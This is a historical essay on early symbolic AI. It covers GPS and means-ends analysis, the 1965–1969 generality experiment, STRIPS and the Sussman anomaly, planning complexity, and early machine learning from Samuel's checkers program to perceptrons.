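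To prepare a task environment, a programmer had to provide:

- the operators, and routines to convert states into GPS's internal format and print them out again;
- a set of differences, and a routine to detect them;
- an order of difficulty for the differences;
- a table of connections between differences and operators;
- similarity tests, which help GPS choose the most suitable of several states or operators;
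- filters to reject unsuitable operators early, although GPS could run without them;
- a test of whether two states are identical.

Much of this was program code. Routines made up 900 of the 2,100 words for logic and 600 of the 900 for missionaries and cannibals. In the puzzle, a state lists who is on each bank and where the boat is, and the ten operators are the five possible boatloads in each direction. GPS normally described an operator by an input form and an output form, but this did not suit these moves, so the programmers wrote a special routine to carry them out. They wrote another to check that the cannibals never outnumbered the missionaries.

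The core of GPS was separate from the subject matter, since the same methods rearranged logical expressions and solved a puzzle about moving missionaries across a river. But the core could not determine which features of a problem mattered, which were hardest to change, or which operators changed them. The task environment supplied this information, so when GPS solved a problem, part of the credit belonged to the person who had chosen the differences and filled in the table. The University of Texas at Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)*, a short course note, describes GPS as an attempt to build a mechanism that could solve problems in a new area if it had specific knowledge about that area.

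Newell, Shaw and Simon thought that GPS could take over some of this work. They believed it would not be difficult to write a program that filled in the table of connections by comparing the two sides of each rule. Newell and Simon's *A Variety of Intelligent Learning in a General Problem Solver* (1959) discusses such possibilities further.

Their 1959 paper offered a trigonometry problem as evidence that the methods carried over to another subject. According to Newell's 1963 guide, the researchers had worked through this example by hand and had still not run trigonometry on GPS. The task was to show that (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x equals 1. The solution used nearly the same differences as in logic. It replaced the tangent and cotangent with sines and cosines, multiplied out the brackets, and reached sin²x + cos²x, which equals 1. This took 33 goals, including several attempts at simplification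 that changed nothing.

In the guide, Newell considered what adding trigonometry to GPS would require. Some of the logic routines would do as a start, including the one that detected differences. But a programmer would need to write a new table of connections, a new order of difficulty and new routines for reading and printing expressions. Algebraic simplification would need its own substantial routine, which had taken about 200 instructions in an earlier version. GPS also had no ready way to handle a sum with an arbitrary number of terms, because its rules required a fixed structure, and someone would have to decide how it should represent numbers and do arithmetic. Newell wrote that adding any new subject still required intimate knowledge of how GPS worked. He had chosen trigonometry because its similarity to logic almost guaranteed that it would be easy, and he expected chess or a different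 kind of puzzle to pose a much more intricate problem of representation.

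## The test of generality: eleven tasks, 1965 to 1969

By 1965 GPS was eight years old and had solved only three kinds of problem, including symbolic logic and the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. Newell and George Ernst, a doctoral student at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, then tested how general its methods were by giving it eleven tasks, from integral calculus to a puzzle about a hungry monkey. Ernst and Newell (1967) reported the experiment in the conference paper *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* and described it at greater length in the book *GPS* (1969), a revision of Ernst's thesis.

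The tasks reflected a change in the field's interests. Newell (1983) recalls in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* that the best early programs each showed that a machine could do one difficult task, such as checkers or symbolic integration. None could do the wide range of trivial things that people call common sense. From the mid-1960s, researchers therefore worked on small artificial puzzles that would have seemed insignificant a few years earlier. Newell warns that he was a partisan in this history, but his account fits the tasks he and Ernst chose.

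### Fixed methods, a wider language

Ernst and Newell kept the problem-solving methods of GPS fixed and extended the language users could describe tasks in. If they had added a new method for every puzzle, GPS would have become a collection of eleven specialist programs. With the methods fixed, any new kind of problem that GPS solved would be evidence that means-ends analysis was general.

The language had to be broad enough to express very different tasks, but GPS also had to be able to work with whatever the user wrote in it. Ordinary English could describe all eleven tasks, but GPS could not have used the descriptions. To use its methods, GPS must compare a state with the goal, identify a difference, find the operators relevant to that difference, and apply one of them. Every addition to the language makes at least one of these steps harder.

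The tasks required several abilities that the logic problems had not. In logic, the user gave GPS the exact expression it had to reach. For an integral, the final expression is the answer, so the user can only specify that it contain no integral sign. The three coins puzzle has two acceptable final arrangements. Sums and products can list their terms in any order, which was awkward for a program whose rules required each part of an expression to be in a fixed place. The moves in the river puzzles do not rewrite a pattern of symbols, so GPS-2-2 had needed a special routine for them.

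### The tasks and the results

| Task | What GPS had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missionaries and cannibals | Take three of each across a river in a boat for two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries | Solved |
| Integration | Integrate two expressions | Solved both |
| Tower of Hanoi | Move four discs to another peg | Solved |
| Predicate calculus | Prove a theorem in a logic that includes "for every" and "there is" | Solved |
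| Father and sons | Take a 200-pound father and two 100-pound sons across a river in a boat that carries 200 pounds | Solved |
| Monkey and bananas | Get a monkey to bananas that hang out of reach, in a room with a box | Solved |
| Three coins | Make three coins show the same face in exactly three moves, turning over two coins each time | Solved |
| Sentence parsing | Work out the grammatical structure of a sentence | Solved |
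| Königsberg bridges | Cross each of seven bridges exactly once | Impossible, which GPS could not recognise |
| Water jugs | Measure two gallons with a five-gallon jug and an eight-gallon jug | Solved by luck |
| Letter series | Continue a series of letters | Solved |

One set of methods therefore solved ten different kinds of problem, which no earlier version of GPS had come close to doing. The tasks are less varied than the list suggests, since two involve crossing a river by boat and most have few possible states. But parsing a sentence and integrating an expression have little in common on the surface, and GPS treated both as a search for operators that would remove differences.

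The monkey's problem shows how well means-ends analysis can work on a task of this sort. The monkey does not have the bananas, and grasping them is the operator that removes this difference. To grasp them, the monkey must be on the box, and the box must be under the bananas. To push the box there, the monkey must be next to it. So the monkey walks to the box, pushes it, climbs up and takes the bananas. The solver finds each step without guessing, from a condition that the next step requires.

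It also shows how much the person describing the task contributes. Newell notes that researchers modelled the puzzle on tasks that the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler's chimpanzee Sultan had solved. For an animal, much of the difficulty is realising that a box can serve as a step. The description given to a program already includes climbing the box as an operator, with the conditions for using it, so the program only has to put four actions in the right order.

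The father and sons task has a similar chain of conditions. The father must cross alone because of his weight, so someone else must bring the boat back for him. Both sons cross first and one returns. The father crosses, the other son brings the boat back, and the two sons cross together. Means-ends analysis can find the step of sending a son back, even though it seems to move away from the goal, because the father needs the boat.

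Except for integration, each kind of task had only one problem, so nobody could tell from the results how often GPS would succeed with other theorems, sentences or series. Specialist programs did far more within their own subjects. James Slagle's SAINT, a 1961 program that did only symbolic integration, solved 84 of the 86 problems Slagle gave it.

### An impossible walk

The seven bridges of Königsberg connected four areas of land, two of them islands. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler proved that no walk could cross every bridge exactly once. Whenever a walker passes through an area, he uses two of its bridges, one to enter and one to leave. Only the areas where the walk starts and ends can therefore have an odd number of bridges, but in Königsberg all four areas had an odd number.

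GPS could look for a route, but it could not reason about all the routes together. Its failure to find a route did not prove that none existed, because it abandoned unpromising goals and might have abandoned the right one. Euler's proof depends on ignoring the order of the crossings and counting the bridges at each area. That is a change of representation, like adding the carries to DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, and GPS could only work within the representation its user had chosen.

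### Why the Tower of Hanoi suited the method

With four discs, the Tower of Hanoi has 81 possible states and a shortest solution of 15 moves. A blind search would have several million sequences of that length to consider. Means-ends analysis needs almost no search if the user gives GPS one difference for each disc that is on the wrong peg and ranks the differences by disc size, with the largest disc as the hardest.

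The discs are numbered from 1, the smallest, to 4. The hardest difference is that disc 4 is on the left-hand peg and should be on the right. The relevant operator is to move disc 4, but this is impossible until the other three are on the middle peg, so getting them there is GPS's first subgoal. The hardest part of this subgoal is to get disc 3 to the middle, which requires discs 1 and 2 to be on the right. To get disc 2 to the right, disc 1 must be in the middle. Disc 1 is free to move, so GPS moves it there, which is the correct first move. The same reasoning produces the other 14 moves.

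The ranking works so well because the solver can always rearrange the smaller discs without moving a larger one. Once disc 4 has reached the right-hand peg, the player can arrange the other three without touching it again, and the same then holds for disc 3. Removing an easy difference therefore never brings back a harder one. Each subgoal also concerns smaller discs than the goal above it, so it meets the requirement that a subgoal be easier than its parent.

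Someone still had to notice this feature and rank the differences to match. If the ranking were reversed, GPS would try to put the smallest disc in place first, and then have to move it again to free the others.

### Why the water jugs did not

In the water jug puzzle, the solver can fill either jug from a tap, empty it into a sink, or pour water from one jug into the other. The goal is to have exactly two gallons in the five-gallon jug. The shortest solution takes four steps.

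| Step | Five-gallon jug | Eight-gallon jug | Difference from the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 2 gallons too little |
| Fill the small jug | 5 | 0 | 3 gallons too much |
| Pour it into the large jug | 0 | 5 | 2 gallons too little |
| Fill the small jug again | 5 | 5 | 3 gallons too much |
| Fill up the large jug from the small one | 2 | 8 | None |

The natural difference to use is the one between the amount of water in the small jug and the amount required. But this alternates between two gallons too little and three too much, so it is no smaller after three steps than after one. The progress is in the large jug, which by then holds five gallons and has room for only three more. The goal does not mention the large jug, so comparing the current state with the goal gives no credit for filling it.

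The differences do not help GPS choose between operators either. When the small jug has too much water in it, emptying it into the sink and pouring it into the large jug both deal with the excess, but only the second leads toward a solution. GPS found a solution, but Ernst and Newell attributed this to luck. A lucky solution was fairly likely because only 26 combinations of water levels can arise, and discarding repeated states eliminates many wrong turns.

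GPS solved both the jug puzzle and the Tower of Hanoi, but a count of solved puzzles hides how much less its method helped with the jugs. In the Tower of Hanoi, the method chose the steps. The jug puzzle was small enough that the method's poor guidance did not matter, but in a larger one GPS would have had to search with little to direct it. Ernst went on to publish a paper in 1969 that studied mathematically when a set of differences is good enough to guarantee success.

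### What the wider language cost

To fit more tasks into GPS, Ernst and Newell had to simplify the differences it could use. The most important result was that the broader program could no longer solve many of the problems its predecessor had solved in logic, the subject GPS had started with.

The logic routines of GPS-2-2 could count how often a letter occurred in a whole expression. Counting letters is very useful in logic but meaningless in problems about jugs of water or discs on pegs. A program that handles all of these with one general procedure needs simpler differences, which give it less guidance.

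The logic problem in the previous section shows what a program can lose in this way. GPS had to turn R·(¬P⊃Q) into (Q∨P)·R. A program that compared the two expressions only place by place would find R on the left where Q∨P should be, and ¬P⊃Q on the right where R should be, so almost everything would look wrong. A program that also compared the letters in the whole expressions would find that none was missing or occurred too often. It would then have to change only the order, the connective and the sign, which are the easy differences to remove.

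Since Ernst and Newell had kept the methods fixed, the lost power must have come largely from something else, most likely the task environment, where programmers had put their knowledge of logic as well-chosen differences. Adding the old logic routines to the new program could have restored that power. But then a programmer would again have had to write special code for a subject, which the wider language was supposed to avoid.

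This is a serious problem for the expectation that a few general methods would suffice, although one experiment with one language does not prove that generality always reduces power. A better language might have let users describe more informative differences for each subject, but someone would still have had to know which differences were informative. The computer scientist Oliver Selfridge and the psychologist Ulric Neisser had described a similar problem in programs that recognised patterns. Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, quotes their observation that no program then in use could "generate test features of its own".

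### Memory and the tasks left out

Descriptions in the new language also used a lot of memory. A single chessboard needed about 1,000 locations, or about 16 per square. The working space of GPS-2-2, about 16,000 words, would have held 16 such boards and nothing else. By comparison, Dreyfus reports that Richard Greenblatt's chess program MacHack once considered 26,000 alternatives for one difficult tournament move. A chess program does not have to keep every position it examines, but GPS kept its goals and states so that it could compare them and return to them later.

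GPS used so much memory partly because of its programming language. The researchers had written it in IPL-V, which stores data as lists in which each item includes a link to the next. Newell recalls that other programmers disliked such languages because the links used up half the memory. A larger computer or a more compact language would have made room for bigger problems.

Chess was missing from the eleven tasks partly for lack of space and partly because Ernst and Newell left out all games, along with some other types of task. The solver of a puzzle chooses every operator and can plan a complete chain from start to goal. In a game, an opponent chooses every second move and tries to block the solver, who therefore needs a plan that works against many possible replies. GPS had no method for this, and adding one would have broken the rule that the methods stay fixed. GPS therefore could not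 test Simon's prediction of a computer chess champion, although it came closer than any other program to testing the expectation that a few general methods would suffice.

### What Ernst and Newell concluded

In January 1967, Ernst and Newell also issued a long technical report on the experiment, *Generality and GPS*. Dreyfus quoted the statement in its preface that "this particular aggregate of IPL-V code should be laid to rest". He took this as a public admission, on the tenth anniversary of Simon's predictions, that GPS was a dead end.

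That goes further than the preface, in which Ernst and Newell retired GPS but denied that their research on general problem solvers had ended. They concluded that a program becomes more general only if its language can describe more tasks in a form that its methods can still use, and that this had proved much harder than separating the methods from the subject. They did not conclude that general methods were a mistake, nor did they claim that GPS could rival specialist programs or that success on eleven small tasks showed it could handle any task.

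Another passage supports Dreyfus better. Ernst and Newell wrote that GPS could solve only modest problems with fairly simple representations, because the program and its data soon filled the computer's memory. They added that with larger memories "conceptual difficulties would remain". This weakens Papert's objection that Dreyfus had relied too much on small machines, since two of the people who knew GPS best did not expect a bigger machine to be enough.

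In 1971 Edward Feigenbaum, Bruce Buchanan and Joshua Lederberg drew a stronger conclusion from the same result. They replied with a case study of their own program, DENDRAL, which used a large store of chemical knowledge to identify molecules.

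## Why means-ends analysis failed on larger problems

Ernst and Newell retired GPS in 1967, but later programs still used means-ends analysis. The best known was STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, which made plans for Shakey, a mobile robot that pushed boxes around a set of rooms. In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) recall that they took GPS as their model of a problem solver. STRIPS had new code, a different computer and a different subject, so the method itself is the likely cause of any difficulties it shared with GPS.

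### Planning for a robot

In STRIPS, a state is a list of logical statements, such as "the robot is at a" and "box 1 is at b". Each operator has preconditions that must hold before the robot can act, a delete list of statements that stop being true, and an add list of statements that become true. For example, to push a box from b to c, the robot and the box must both be at b. The push deletes the statements that they are at b and adds statements that they are at c.

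STRIPS first tried to prove that the goal followed from the present state. If it could not, the unfinished proof served as the difference, and the program looked for an operator whose add list would let the proof continue. That operator's preconditions became the next subgoal. This let STRIPS determine which operators were relevant to which differences, whereas GPS had needed a person to fill in its table of connections. STRIPS had only a rough substitute for the order of difficulty, a score based on the number and type of goals still open and the complexity of the difference.

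Fikes and Nilsson (1971) tested their STRIPS program on three tasks in a simulated corridor with four rooms. It took 66 seconds to plan how to push three boxes together, 123 to plan how to reach a place in another room, and 113 to plan how to turn on a high light switch by standing on a box. Its search made few wrong turns, and none in the three-box task. But the plans had only four to six steps, and in one of them the robot climbed onto a box and straight down again before pushing it to the switch. Fikes and Nilsson warned against giving such a system a problem too far beyond what it could already do, because the combinatorics of search would make a solution unlikely.

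### Finding differences and ranking them

Means-ends analysis needs differences that measure progress. Ernst (1969), in *Sufficient conditions for the success of GPS*, derived mathematical conditions that guarantee the method will succeed. In plain terms, every difference must have operators that can remove it, and the differences must be ranked so that removing an easier one never brings back a harder one. The Tower of Hanoi meets these conditions if the user ranks the discs by size, but the water jug puzzle does not if the only difference is the amount of water in the small jug.

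In *Macro-Operators*, Korf (1985) states the central requirement in terms of subgoals, which the solver must be able to achieve in some order without ever undoing an earlier one. He calls such subgoals serializable and points out that every solvable problem has some, since the solver can repeat the subgoal "get one move closer to the goal" until it finishes. But this is useless in practice if the solver has to search exhaustively to tell whether a move leads closer. The difficulty is to find differences that are both reliable and quick to check.

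More memory would not have solved this for GPS, because it had no procedure for finding differences. Later researchers wrote such procedures. Korf (1982), in *A Program That Learns to Solve Rubik's Cube*, mentions a program by Michael Goldstein that constructed suitable tables for GPS, but only for puzzles already known to have good differences. Guvenir and Ernst (1990) described a method that learned the information people had to give GPS. Programs could therefore choose the differences, but no such program can find a good ranking of them where none exists.

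### When one subgoal undoes another

STRIPS chose operators by what they added and ignored what they deleted, so a step toward one goal could undo another that the program had already achieved. Gerald Sussman of MIT found an example with only three blocks, which became known as the Sussman anomaly. Block C stands on block A, and block B stands on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. The robot can move only one block at a time, and that block must have nothing on top of it.

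Tate (1975), in *Interacting Goals and Their Use*, traces how STRIPS and Sussman's own program, HACKER, arrive at a plan with two unnecessary steps.

| Step | Plan found by STRIPS and HACKER | Shortest plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take C off A | Take C off A |
| 2 | Put A on B | Put B on C |
| 3 | Take A off B | Put A on B |
| 4 | Put B on C | |
| 5 | Put A on B | |

STRIPS starts with the goal of putting A on B and achieves it in two steps. To put B on C, it must then clear B, which undoes the first goal. The opposite order is worse because B goes onto C while C is still on A, so the robot must take the whole stack apart to free A. If a step undoes a goal already achieved, HACKER tries the other order. When that fails too, it lets the step undo the goal and produces the same five steps.

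The shortest plan clears A as a step toward one goal, achieves the other goal, and then finishes the first. Neither program could find this plan, because both relied on the assumption that they could finish one goal before starting the next. Tate still thought this assumption a very powerful heuristic, since few of the possible ways of mixing the steps are worth considering. His program INTERPLAN kept the assumption until it led to a conflict, and then moved the step that had caused the conflict earlier in the plan. It found the three-step solution in about two seconds.

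In the anomaly, an unlucky choice of subgoals adds two steps to the solution. Other interactions between subgoals cannot be undone. For example, if a computer has to swap the values in two registers, copying the first value into the second register erases the value that should go into the first.

Korf attributes the trouble with the blocks to the way people stated the goal. If they add that C must be on the table, GPS can solve any such problem by building the stack from the bottom up. For Rubik's Cube, however, nobody knows a practical set of subgoals that a solver can achieve in order without disturbing the earlier ones. Every published method moves pieces that are already in place to position the next one. Exhaustive search is also impractical, because the standard cube has about 4 × 10^19 states and a computer making a million twists a second would need 700,000 years on average.

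Korf also checked whether a simple score could guide a search. He used a smaller cube with two pieces along each edge, which has 3,674,160 states, and computed how many moves each state was from the solution. The average was 8.76 and the maximum was 11. He tried four plausible scores, such as the number of pieces already in the right position, and none of them helped. For almost every value of every score, the average distance was within 10 per cent of 8.76, and the states that looked closest to the solution were farther away than average.

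Korf's remedy was the macro, a fixed sequence of moves that may disturb the finished part of the cube but restores it by the end, with one more piece in place. The 1982 program took about 15 minutes to find the 238 macros it needed. It could then solve any scrambled cube without searching, in fewer moves than most people use. Korf called the solver a generalisation of GPS and regarded the search for macros as a new weak method for learning. This is evidence for general methods, although at that stage he had written separate programs for the cube and for a sliding-tile puzzle.

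Hardware was part of the obstacle. The program used about 200,000 words of memory, roughly six times the memory of the computers that ran GPS-2-2. But GPS also could not store a useful sequence of operators and treat it as a single step. Korf suspected that any useful score for the cube would be complicated, and later work supports him. According to cuberoot.me's *Rubik's Cube as a Group* (2026), the 2019 program DeepCubeA estimates the distance to the solution with a neural network trained on scrambled cubes.

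### How hard planning can be

If a state consists of n true-or-false statements, there are 2^n possible states, so thirty statements give more than a billion. The plan itself can also be impractically long. A Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs is easy to describe, and choosing the right differences removes almost all the search, but the shortest solution still takes 1,048,575 moves.

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, studied how hard it is in the worst case to decide whether a plan exists, using a simplified form of STRIPS with a fixed list of statements. He showed that this problem is, in general, PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem (as n² or n³, for instance), however long it takes. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, since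 a fast method for any one of them would yield a fast method for every problem in the class. Computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

The proof represents a computer's operation as a planning problem. Some statements describe the symbol in each place in the computer's memory, and others describe what the computer is about to do. Three simple operators carry out each step of the computation, and a plan exists exactly when the computation ends by accepting its input. A planning problem can therefore represent any computation that fits into a limited memory, even if no operator has more than two preconditions and two effects.

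The result applies to every planning method, not just means-ends analysis. But Bylander also identified three restricted kinds of problem for which one can always decide quickly whether a plan exists. Only one of them looked easy for means-ends analysis, the kind in which operators have no preconditions. GPS made progress by turning an operator's unmet preconditions into subgoals, which is never necessary in these problems.

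A worst-case result does not show how hard ordinary problems are. Bylander noted that average running times might be much better, and that under certain assumptions most planning problems of this type can be solved efficiently. A slightly modified version of the blocks problem is always easy, since the robot can put every block on the table and then build the stacks from the bottom. The worst case is hard for people too, so the theorem does not explain why they solve problems that GPS could not. But if PSPACE-complete problems have no efficient algorithm, as computer scientists believe, the theorem does rule out a planner that is fast on every problem one can describe to it.

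Faster hardware helps little with the hard cases. With ten operators to try at each step, a machine a million times as fast can search only six steps further in the same time.

### The work done by the representation

Saul Amarel, a computer scientist at RCA Laboratories, showed in 1968 how much of a problem's difficulty can lie in its description. He reformulated the missionaries and cannibals puzzle several times, and each version left less to search.

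If a state records which bank each of the six people and the boat is on, there are 128 possible states. But the missionaries are interchangeable, and so are the cannibals, so a state only needs to record the boat's position and how many of each group are on the starting bank. That leaves 32 states. Less obviously, both banks are safe exactly when the starting bank has no missionaries, all three missionaries, or as many missionaries as cannibals. Only 20 states meet this condition, and the solver no longer has to check the two banks separately.

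Amarel also used the puzzle's symmetry. Reversing a solution and exchanging the two banks gives another solution. The shortest solution has 11 crossings, so a solver that finds the first five and a suitable sixth can obtain the rest by reflection. Finally, he combined several crossings into a single larger step, which Korf credits as the origin of the macro. After these changes, so little search remains that almost any method would succeed.

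The programmers of GPS had already made the first of these changes when they gave it five possible boatloads in each direction, instead of the 21 there would have been with named individuals. GPS could not have made this change itself because it had no operators that acted on descriptions. The improved versions need less memory and time than the original, so the machines did not cause this limit. Amarel wanted to learn how a program might find better representations, but he found these by hand.

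### Another uniform method: resolution

Researchers who preferred formal logic had a general method of their own. In 1965 the logician J. Alan Robinson published resolution, a single rule of inference that can replace all the others in a computer proof. From "P or Q" and "not-P or R", it derives "Q or R". To prove a statement, a program assumes the opposite and applies the rule until it reaches a contradiction. Suppose a box is in room 1 or room 2, and it is not in room 1. To prove that it is in room 2, the program assumes that it is not. That assumption and the first fact imply that the box is in room 1, which contradicts the second fact.

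If a statement follows from the given facts, resolution can eventually prove it, whatever the subject. But the rule does not specify which facts to combine. A thousand statements form 499,500 pairs. Many of these pairs cannot be combined, but each new conclusion adds more pairs to try.

Cordell Green applied resolution to planning in his question-answering program QA3, which the Stanford Research Institute used for its robot before STRIPS. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) explain QA3's method in *STRIPS*, an early technical note on their own program. To plan how to get box B to place b, QA3 tried to prove that a state existed in which B was at b. The proof had to construct that state by applying operators to the starting state, so the sequence of operators in the proof was the plan.

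This made planning a special case of logic, but each operator needed extra rules about everything it left unchanged, such as a rule that a box stays where it is when the robot walks across the room. After ten walks, the program might need ten separate steps to prove that the box had not moved. Researchers call this the frame problem. QA3 also had to search for a sequence of actions and for the logical proof about each state at the same time, and Nilsson and Fikes described the result as "gross inefficiency".

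By 1971 QA3 had failed to solve a version of the three-boxes task that STRIPS solved easily in four actions, and had managed only a simpler version that required two. STRIPS did better because it used logic only to answer questions about a single state, chose its actions by means-ends analysis, and assumed that anything an operator did not mention stayed the same. Of the two general methods, means-ends analysis was clearly better for planning, but both had difficulty as problems grew.

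### The Lighthill report and the question of hardware

In Britain, the combinatorial explosion became a central criticism of the whole field. In 1973 the Science Research Council, which funded university research, published an outside assessment it had requested from the applied mathematician James Lighthill. He argued that researchers had not faced up to the explosion. As a program's store of facts grows, the number of ways to combine them grows much faster, so a method that works in a small demonstration can fail on a large body of knowledge. He thought the more successful programs owed their results to the knowledge people had given them about a particular subject.

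John McCarthy, who led AI research at Stanford, replied that Lighthill had misunderstood the field. Lighthill had divided it into automation, the study of the brain, and the building of robots as a bridge between the two. McCarthy objected that this left out the study of problem solving as a subject in its own right. That is a fair defence of the research, but it does not answer Lighthill's charge about the combinatorial explosion. Researchers could hardly deny the explosion, since Newell, Shaw and Simon had seen the Logic Theorist's running times climb steeply in the 1950s, but they could dispute whether better heuristics or more knowledge would contain it.

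Some of Lighthill's diagnosis had support inside the field. Goldstein and Papert, in *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, wrote that a decade of experience had shown that uniform search and logic were "hopelessly inefficient" on complex problems that involve a lot of knowledge. They wanted faster machines with more memory for some purposes, especially vision and speech, but did not think hardware was the fundamental difficulty. Papert had once criticised Dreyfus for judging computers by the small machines of the first decade, so his agreement on this point carries some weight. But he and Goldstein were also arguing for a rival approach based on knowledge.

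### No free lunch

People sometimes take a 1997 mathematical result as proof that no general method can work. David Wolpert and William Macready considered programs that look for the best value of a function by trying one point after another. Their "no free lunch" theorems show that, averaged over all possible functions, all such programs do equally well if they never try the same point twice, so a sensible strategy is no better than a random one.

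The reason is that if all functions are equally likely, the values a program has seen tell it nothing about the rest. Suppose three closed boxes each contain a 0 or a 1. There are eight ways to fill them, and four of these have a 1 in the first box. The second box contains a 1 in two of those four and a 0 in the other two, so opening the first box doesn't help in choosing which box to open next.

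But almost all the functions in this average are as patternless as a list of coin tosses, and people rarely need to solve problems like that. Real problems share structure. For instance, similar states often have similar values, and one can often work on parts of a problem separately. A method that exploits such regularities can do better than its rivals on the problems people face and worse only on problems nobody cares about. Simon's 1957 claim was about the range of problems to which people had applied their minds, so the theorems do not refute it.

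They do imply that a general method must rest on some assumption about what its problems have in common. Means-ends analysis assumes that a solver can deal with differences more or less one at a time. Korf made a similar point about the programs that followed STRIPS, which worked only where treating the subgoals as independent was a good first approximation, as it was for a robot's errands in a few rooms but not for Rubik's Cube.

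## Why machine learning was set aside, 1956 to 1983

The General Problem Solver relied on people to choose the differences that guided its search. A program that learned them from experience would have needed less help, and machine learning was as old as heuristic search. In February 1956, Arthur Samuel of IBM demonstrated on television a program that learned to play checkers. Yet from the mid-1960s to about 1980, the leading American AI laboratories put most of their effort into other work.

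### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel's program looked several moves ahead and scored each position it could reach. The score was a sum of terms, such as the number of squares a player could move to, each multiplied by a coefficient. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) explained how the program adjusted the coefficients.

His method used the fact that looking ahead usually makes a score more accurate. At each turn, the program compared the score it had given its previous position with the score it got by looking ahead from the current one. If the new score was higher, the old one had probably been too low, so the program gave more weight to the terms that had raised it. It practised against a second version of itself, whose coefficients stayed fixed during each game. When the learning version won, the second version copied its coefficients.

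In the first 28 games, the program went from extremely poor play to a level that people described as better than average. Samuel reported that it learned to play better than he did in eight to ten hours of machine time.

The program's reputation soon exceeded its ability. In 1962 it beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's best players. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints an analysis by Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the team behind the champion program Chinook. Nealey did not win the Connecticut title until 1966, and he lost the game by moving the last piece that guarded his back row. The program then blundered, but Nealey missed the chance to draw. He won a six-game rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against the two players in the world championship match.

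In 1967, Samuel acknowledged in his second paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, that the best players could still beat the program. The first defect he listed was that the program could choose among 38 terms he had written but could not invent new ones. He had made no progress on this since 1959. Samuel's terms had the same role as the differences in GPS, and in both programs a person had to think of them.

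### Pandemonium and the perceptron

In 1958 Oliver Selfridge presented Pandemonium, a design for a program that recognises patterns. Its lowest units, which he called demons, each look for one feature, such as a horizontal bar. Each unit at the next level stands for one possible answer, such as the letter A, and adds up the features, each multiplied by a weight. The program chooses the answer with the highest total. Selfridge first applied the idea to telling dots from dashes in hand-sent Morse code. The program learns by changing the weights, and he also proposed that it discard useless feature detectors and make new ones by altering or combining the useful ones. But as he and Neisser later observed, no working program could yet generate its own features.

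Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, developed the perceptron. His machine, the Mark I, had 400 light sensors randomly connected to 512 association units. An association unit switched on if it received enough signals from its sensors. An output unit multiplied each association unit's signal by a weight, added the results, and produced a "yes" if the sum exceeded a threshold.

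Only these weights changed during learning. If x is 1 for an association unit that is on and 0 for one that is off, t is the correct answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) and y is the machine's answer, the rule for each weight w is:

w becomes w + (t − y)x

Nothing changes after a correct answer. After a wrong "no", the weight of every active unit goes up by one, and after a wrong "yes" it goes down by one. The threshold can be adjusted in the same way. Rosenblatt and others proved that if some set of weights gives the right answer for every example, this rule will find such a set after a finite number of corrections.

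In July 1958 the US Navy, which paid for the research, showed reporters a simulation on an IBM 704 that learned in about 50 trials to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the finished machine to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Rosenblatt (1962) had a more modest aim, and called the perceptron "first and foremost a brain model", which he had simplified so that he could analyse it.

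Samuel thought networks of this kind should lead to general-purpose learning machines, but that practical ones were a long way off because the networks people could build were so small compared with an animal's nervous system. His own approach needed a new program for each application, but it worked at once. Researchers therefore faced the same choice between generality and power in learning as in problem solving.

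### A proposal for GPS to learn

Newell, Shaw and Simon saw that GPS needed to learn, and they proposed that it find its own differences. Newell and Simon issued the proposal as a RAND report in 1959, and it appeared in a book in 1960 with Shaw as co-author. GPS would treat the choice of differences as another problem to solve, in which each state was a set of differences and each operator changed the set. A program can judge such a set without solving whole problems. For example, a difference is useless if no operator can remove it, and it gives no guidance if every operator affects it.

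Using GPS to search for good differences in logic was an elegant way to extend a general method. But GPS would need another set of differences for comparing sets of differences, and a person would have to supply those.

The proposal did not become part of the working program. Newell returned to the subject in an August 1962 conference paper, *Learning, Generality and Problem-Solving*. But people still had to supply the differences for GPS-2-2, which he documented six months later, and for the 1967 version.

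### Credit, data and computing time

Samuel's games lasted 68 moves on average. If a program's only feedback is that it lost, it has no way to determine which of its 34 or so moves were responsible. In 1961 Minsky named this the credit-assignment problem. Samuel reduced the problem by comparing scores during the game, but his first version still gave credit to positions that allowed a spectacular move rather than to the quiet moves that had prepared it. He then changed the program to wait for a substantial shift in the score before adjusting anything. This helped, but the program could still credit a position that came too early.

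Networks had a similar problem. The perceptron rule works because every adjustable weight feeds directly into the output, so it is clear which way to change each one. If the connections to the association units could change too, it would be unclear which of them had caused a wrong answer. Rosenblatt experimented with such networks but had no rule for them with a comparable guarantee.

Data and computing time were also scarce. Samuel had his checkers program memorise positions and their scores. It stored about 53,000, which improved its openings and endgames but not its middle game. He estimated that a significant improvement there would take at least 20 times as many positions, and that collecting them would take too much machine time. His figures are good evidence that hardware limited learning. But hardware alone does not explain why researchers turned away from learning, because GPS also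 ran out of memory and they continued to work on heuristic search.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert showed what perceptrons with one layer of adjustable weights can and cannot compute. They asked whether there were any weights that would give the right answers, so their main results do not depend on the learning rule.

The simplest example has two points and an output unit connected directly to them. The unit should output "yes" if exactly one point is on. With weights a and b and threshold T, four conditions must hold.

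| First point | Second point | Correct answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | No | 0 is not more than T |
| On | Off | Yes | a is more than T |
| Off | On | Yes | b is more than T |
| On | On | No | a + b is not more than T |

The two middle conditions imply that a + b is more than 2T. Since T is not negative, a + b is also more than T, which contradicts the last condition, so no weights can work. But a perceptron can solve this problem if it has an association unit that switches on only when both points are on. The output unit can then add the two points and subtract twice that unit's signal.

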